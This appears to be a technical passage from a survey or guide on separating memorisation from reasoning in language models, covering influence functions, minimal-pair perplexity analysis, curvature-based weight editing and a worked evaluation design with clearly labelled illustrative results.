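If a model answers from stored text, the probability it gives an answer should rise with how often that answer appears in the text. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, using EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. They matched phrases in a question with phrases of similar meaning in its answer, such as "capital of Australia" and "Canberra". They counted how often both phrases occur in the same document and divided that by the number of times the question phrase occurs. They then calculated the rank correlation between this ratio and the probability the model gave to the answer phrase.

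The correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, where it exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. On MMLU subjects that mostly test knowledge, it exceeded 0.25 but fell as models grew. On GSM8K and a translation test, it was not statistically significant.

The GSM8K result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of this correlation, so a model that guessed at random would appear to generalise very well. A low correlation is evidence of problem solving only if the answers are correct.

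Even a simple comparison of word frequencies can predict some benchmark scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, calculated

$$\text{UCE} = -\sum_w Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

where P(w) is the frequency of a word in the training text and Q(w) is its frequency in the test. A lower value means a closer match. They trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on three collections of web text, and on all eight tests they compared, a closer match went with a higher score.

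Kim and colleagues selected training documents that matched the vocabulary of seven chosen tests. In one collection, this raised a 3.33-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.8 to 64.6 percent on those tests and from 44.9 to 45.6 percent on four others. Copied test questions explained little of the effect. In another collection, a smaller model kept 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain after they removed documents that overlapped with the tests. The vocabulary-match measure did not predict scores on grammar and arithmetic. An evaluator should therefore include tests whose vocabulary the change did not favour.

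Word counts don't identify the documents that shaped an answer. Influence functions attempt this by estimating how the loss on an answer a would change if training had left out a document d:

$$I(d,a) = \nabla L(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

∇L(d) lists how the loss on the document responds to a small change in each weight, and ∇L(a) does the same for the answer. If the two lists are similar, training on the document also lowers the loss on the answer, and the score is high. H corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. H is far too large to compute for a big model, so researchers approximate it.

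Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored the influence of 5 million training documents on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Yet documents outside the top 500 contained steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems.

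The influential documents for mathematics more often showed a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, while answers to factual questions mostly depended on different documents. This suggests that the models had learned a procedure. But the sample covered only a small part of the training data, so influential documents containing the answers could be outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider that unlikely for such simple sums.

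A stricter check is to retrain a model without the relevant text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked whether influence functions could find the sentences responsible. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the best result was 35 percent, though many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France.

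Not finding an answer among the influential documents is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The contrast between facts and mathematics in the Cohere models is more informative because the same method produced both results, though the method may not work equally well for the two subjects.

Removing the supporting text lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for facts with enough support in Wikipedia. The filter may have missed some mentions, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones.

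With a separate datastore, the evaluator can run this kind of test without retraining by deleting the passages that support an answer and asking the question again. If the answer changes, but stays the same when the evaluator instead deletes an equal number of unrelated passages, the model relied on the supporting passages.

### Checking which words improved

To see where a gain occurred, evaluators can split perplexity by overlap with stored text, as in the RETRO experiments, or by dependence on distant text, as in LongPPL. Minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only a word or two, can also show whether the gain came on the words that matter.

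Prins and colleagues put both sentences of a pair into one prompt, with one labelled grammatical and the other ungrammatical. A second prompt swaps the sentences, so its labels are wrong. Every word appears in both prompts, and its probability, p₁ in the first and p₂ in the second, may change. The share of the change that falls on the differing words is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{differing words}} \left|\frac{1}{p_1}-\frac{1}{p_2}\right|}{\sum_{\text{all tokens}} \left|\frac{1}{p_1}-\frac{1}{p_2}\right|}$$

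Suppose "herself" has a probability of 0.5 in the correct prompt and 0.1 in the swapped one. Its perplexity rises from 2 to 10, a difference of 8. If "himself" differs by 4 and all other tokens together by 12, the two pronouns account for half of the total difference.

As a check, the team compared strings of invented words with the same strings containing one real word. Most of the difference fell on that word, as it should. In pairs that tested whether a sentence was ambiguous, the differing words sometimes accounted for the whole difference. In pairs about stereotypes, the full stop at the end also contributed. Across tasks, accuracy was unrelated to the share of the difference that fell on the differing words.

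The finding that the differing words explained at most half of the difference on two grammar tasks needs some caution. It comes from a second score, which averages the shares of the differing words instead of adding them, then subtracts a typical token's share. Two words that explain everything have an average share of only 0.5, so the formula itself may produce the limit. (Some scores on the ambiguity task appear to exceed what the printed formula allows, so the actual calculation may have differed.)

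Measuring a token's perplexity as 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it, gives great weight to improbable tokens. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.005 adds 100 to a token's perplexity, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 adds only 8. The loss rises by 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.61 nats in the second. An evaluator should check that the conclusion holds on both scales.

One can test a change to a model by comparing the margin between the right and wrong word before and after the change. This would catch cases like the Copsi question, where a datastore improved perplexity by making the correct word more probable but raised the probability of a wrong word even more.

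Newer sets of minimal pairs make such tests possible in many languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages and includes results for a 5-gram model, which helps identify pairs that counting alone can solve. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) applies the approach beyond grammar but warns that a word's form can affect its probability independently of its meaning.

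### Removing memorised text from the weights

Researchers can remove parts of the weights of an ordinary network, which has no datastore to delete. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* with OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction.

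For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in a few directions, but those directions differ from one passage to the next. Averaged over 20 million tokens, they look almost flat. Directions that many texts use remain steep. In three late layers, the team kept the steepest directions, which accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature, and removed the rest. The model then kept these shares of its original scores:

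| Task | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Removing the directions raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, or by 0.18 nats per token, but hardly changed logical reasoning. The directions therefore helped the model predict text but contributed little to its performance on these logic tests.

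The edit harmed mathematics more than factual recall. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums, or a precise mechanism for addition that it rarely uses on other text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two, so damage from such an edit doesn't prove that an ability depended on memorisation.

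The separation also depends on which layer is examined and which data is used to measure curvature. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a small image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise, which it could only memorise. Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer preserved nearly all of its accuracy on ordinary pictures, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30 percent. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together, so the method could not separate them. In a related experiment with mislabelled pictures, separation in a later layer was much clearer when the team measured curvature only on correctly labelled pictures.

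Language models don't seem to store memorised text in one standard place. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that the lower layers of Pythia models were the most involved in memorisation, whereas Merullo and colleagues edited late layers of OLMo-2. An evaluator should try editing several layers and compare the results with those of removing random directions of similar size.

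A model can lose memorised text without its perplexity rising. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing selected attention heads reduced recitation, while perplexity on WikiText stayed the same or fell. Removing heads at random also reduced recitation but severely damaged the models' predictions. Perplexity alone therefore can't show how much text a model has memorised.

If a model has a separate memory component, the evaluator can switch it off. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), this cut recall of stored facts from 99.8 to 33 percent. But a network trained with a memory may fail for reasons other than the lost information when the memory is removed, as in the Engram experiment. Filling the memory with irrelevant text is a useful second control because it keeps the component running.

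### A worked design

The following design is a synthesis of these methods and the earlier experiments, not a published standard. It compares four systems:

- the base model;
- the same model with the new memory;
- the same model with a memory of equal size, filled with text irrelevant to the tests;
- a larger base model from the same family, saved at the point in training where its perplexity matches that of the model with the new memory.

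The larger model shows how well models with that perplexity usually solve problems. If the network learned its memory table during training, swapping the table's contents afterwards would be too disruptive, so the developer should train a separate copy of the network with a frozen random table.

The evaluator sorts the test tokens once, by whether they continue a string found in the relevant memory, and uses the same groups for every system. The memory contains the answers to the recall questions. The reasoning problems are new, and neither they nor their answers are in the memory. The instruction-following test uses instructions like those in IFEval. Base models often ignore instructions, so both base models need the same post-training before this test.

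These invented results illustrate a gain that comes almost entirely from lookup. They assume that 30 percent of the tokens overlap with the memory:

| Measure | Base | Relevant memory | Irrelevant memory | Larger base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 10.1 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Perplexity, overlapping tokens | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Perplexity, other tokens | 15.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
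| Recall questions (%) | 40 | 55 | 39 | 52 |
| New reasoning problems (%) | 30 | 30 | 29 | 42 |
| Instructions followed (%) | 60 | 58 | 57 | 70 |

The relevant memory and the larger model have the same overall perplexity. But the memory helps only with overlapping tokens and recall, while the larger model improves on everything. Other results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
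|---|---|
| Only the relevant memory improves reasoning | The stored text helps the model solve problems |
| Both memories improve reasoning equally | Extra computation or averaging helps, whatever the text |
| The relevant memory improves reasoning as much as the larger model does | The lower perplexity reflects about the usual gain in ability |
| Neither the relevant memory nor the larger model improves reasoning | The test may be too easy or too hard to detect a gain |
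| Both memories make instruction following worse | Mixing in stored text interferes with the request |

If only the relevant memory improves reasoning, the evaluator should read the retrieved passages to check that they don't practically state the answers.

The reasoning problems could also come in pairs, as in *MemoReason* (2026), which matches tasks about real facts with fictitious tasks of the same structure. Accuracy was up to 15.7 percent lower on the fictitious versions, although the models' wrong answers rarely repeated the real facts. If a memory adds eight points of accuracy on the factual versions and one on the fictitious versions, most of its benefit depends on familiar material.

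In *Memory Dial* by Zhang and Emami (2026), increasing the pressure to memorise during training raised accuracy on examples the models had seen, while accuracy on unseen examples stayed stable. A score that mixes seen and unseen examples could therefore rise without any improvement on the unseen ones.

### Choosing the settings

Tuning a memory for the lowest perplexity can give it too much influence on reasoning. Suppose a lookup component gives the right token a far higher probability than the network does on a share f of tokens, and gives it zero on the rest. Apart from terms that don't depend on the interpolation weight λ, the average loss is approximately

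$$-f\ln\lambda - (1-f)\ln(1-\lambda)$$

Perplexity is lowest when λ, the weight on the stored text, equals f, the fraction of tokens that the stored text helps predict. If ordinary text repeats stored text in a way that helps on 20 percent of tokens, the best weight is about 0.2. The same weight then applies to every step of an arithmetic problem, where the stored text may be useless.

The evaluator should therefore choose settings using separate practice questions that cover recall, reasoning and following instructions, and fix those settings before running the final tests. If the developer chooses a different weight for each task, a task's practice questions must not reappear in its test. Both memories should get the same amount of tuning. Results for several weights, including zero, would also show whether a fall in reasoning scores comes from the memory itself or from a poor choice of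 weight.

### Comparing answers question by question

All four systems should answer the same questions, and the evaluator should record which answers change. Let g be the number of questions that only the changed model gets right, l the number that only the original gets right, and n the total. The change in accuracy is (g − l)/n, and its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

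Suppose a memory raises the number of correct answers from 600 to 630 out of 1,000. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the gain of 3 points could easily be chance. The paired results might support a different conclusion:

| Answers gained | Answers lost | Standard error (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 215 | 185 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

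A net gain of 30 answers is almost certainly a real improvement if 40 were gained and 10 lost, but it could be chance if 215 were gained and 185 lost. In the second case, the memory has changed 400 answers, and the evaluator can examine the 185 lost ones for the kinds of error that lookups caused in the kNN-LM experiments, such as a number copied from another problem.

If the test includes several versions of each problem, the results for those versions are not independent. The evaluator should average the change within each problem first, then calculate the standard error across problems. Otherwise, 50 versions of each of 20 problems would count as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.
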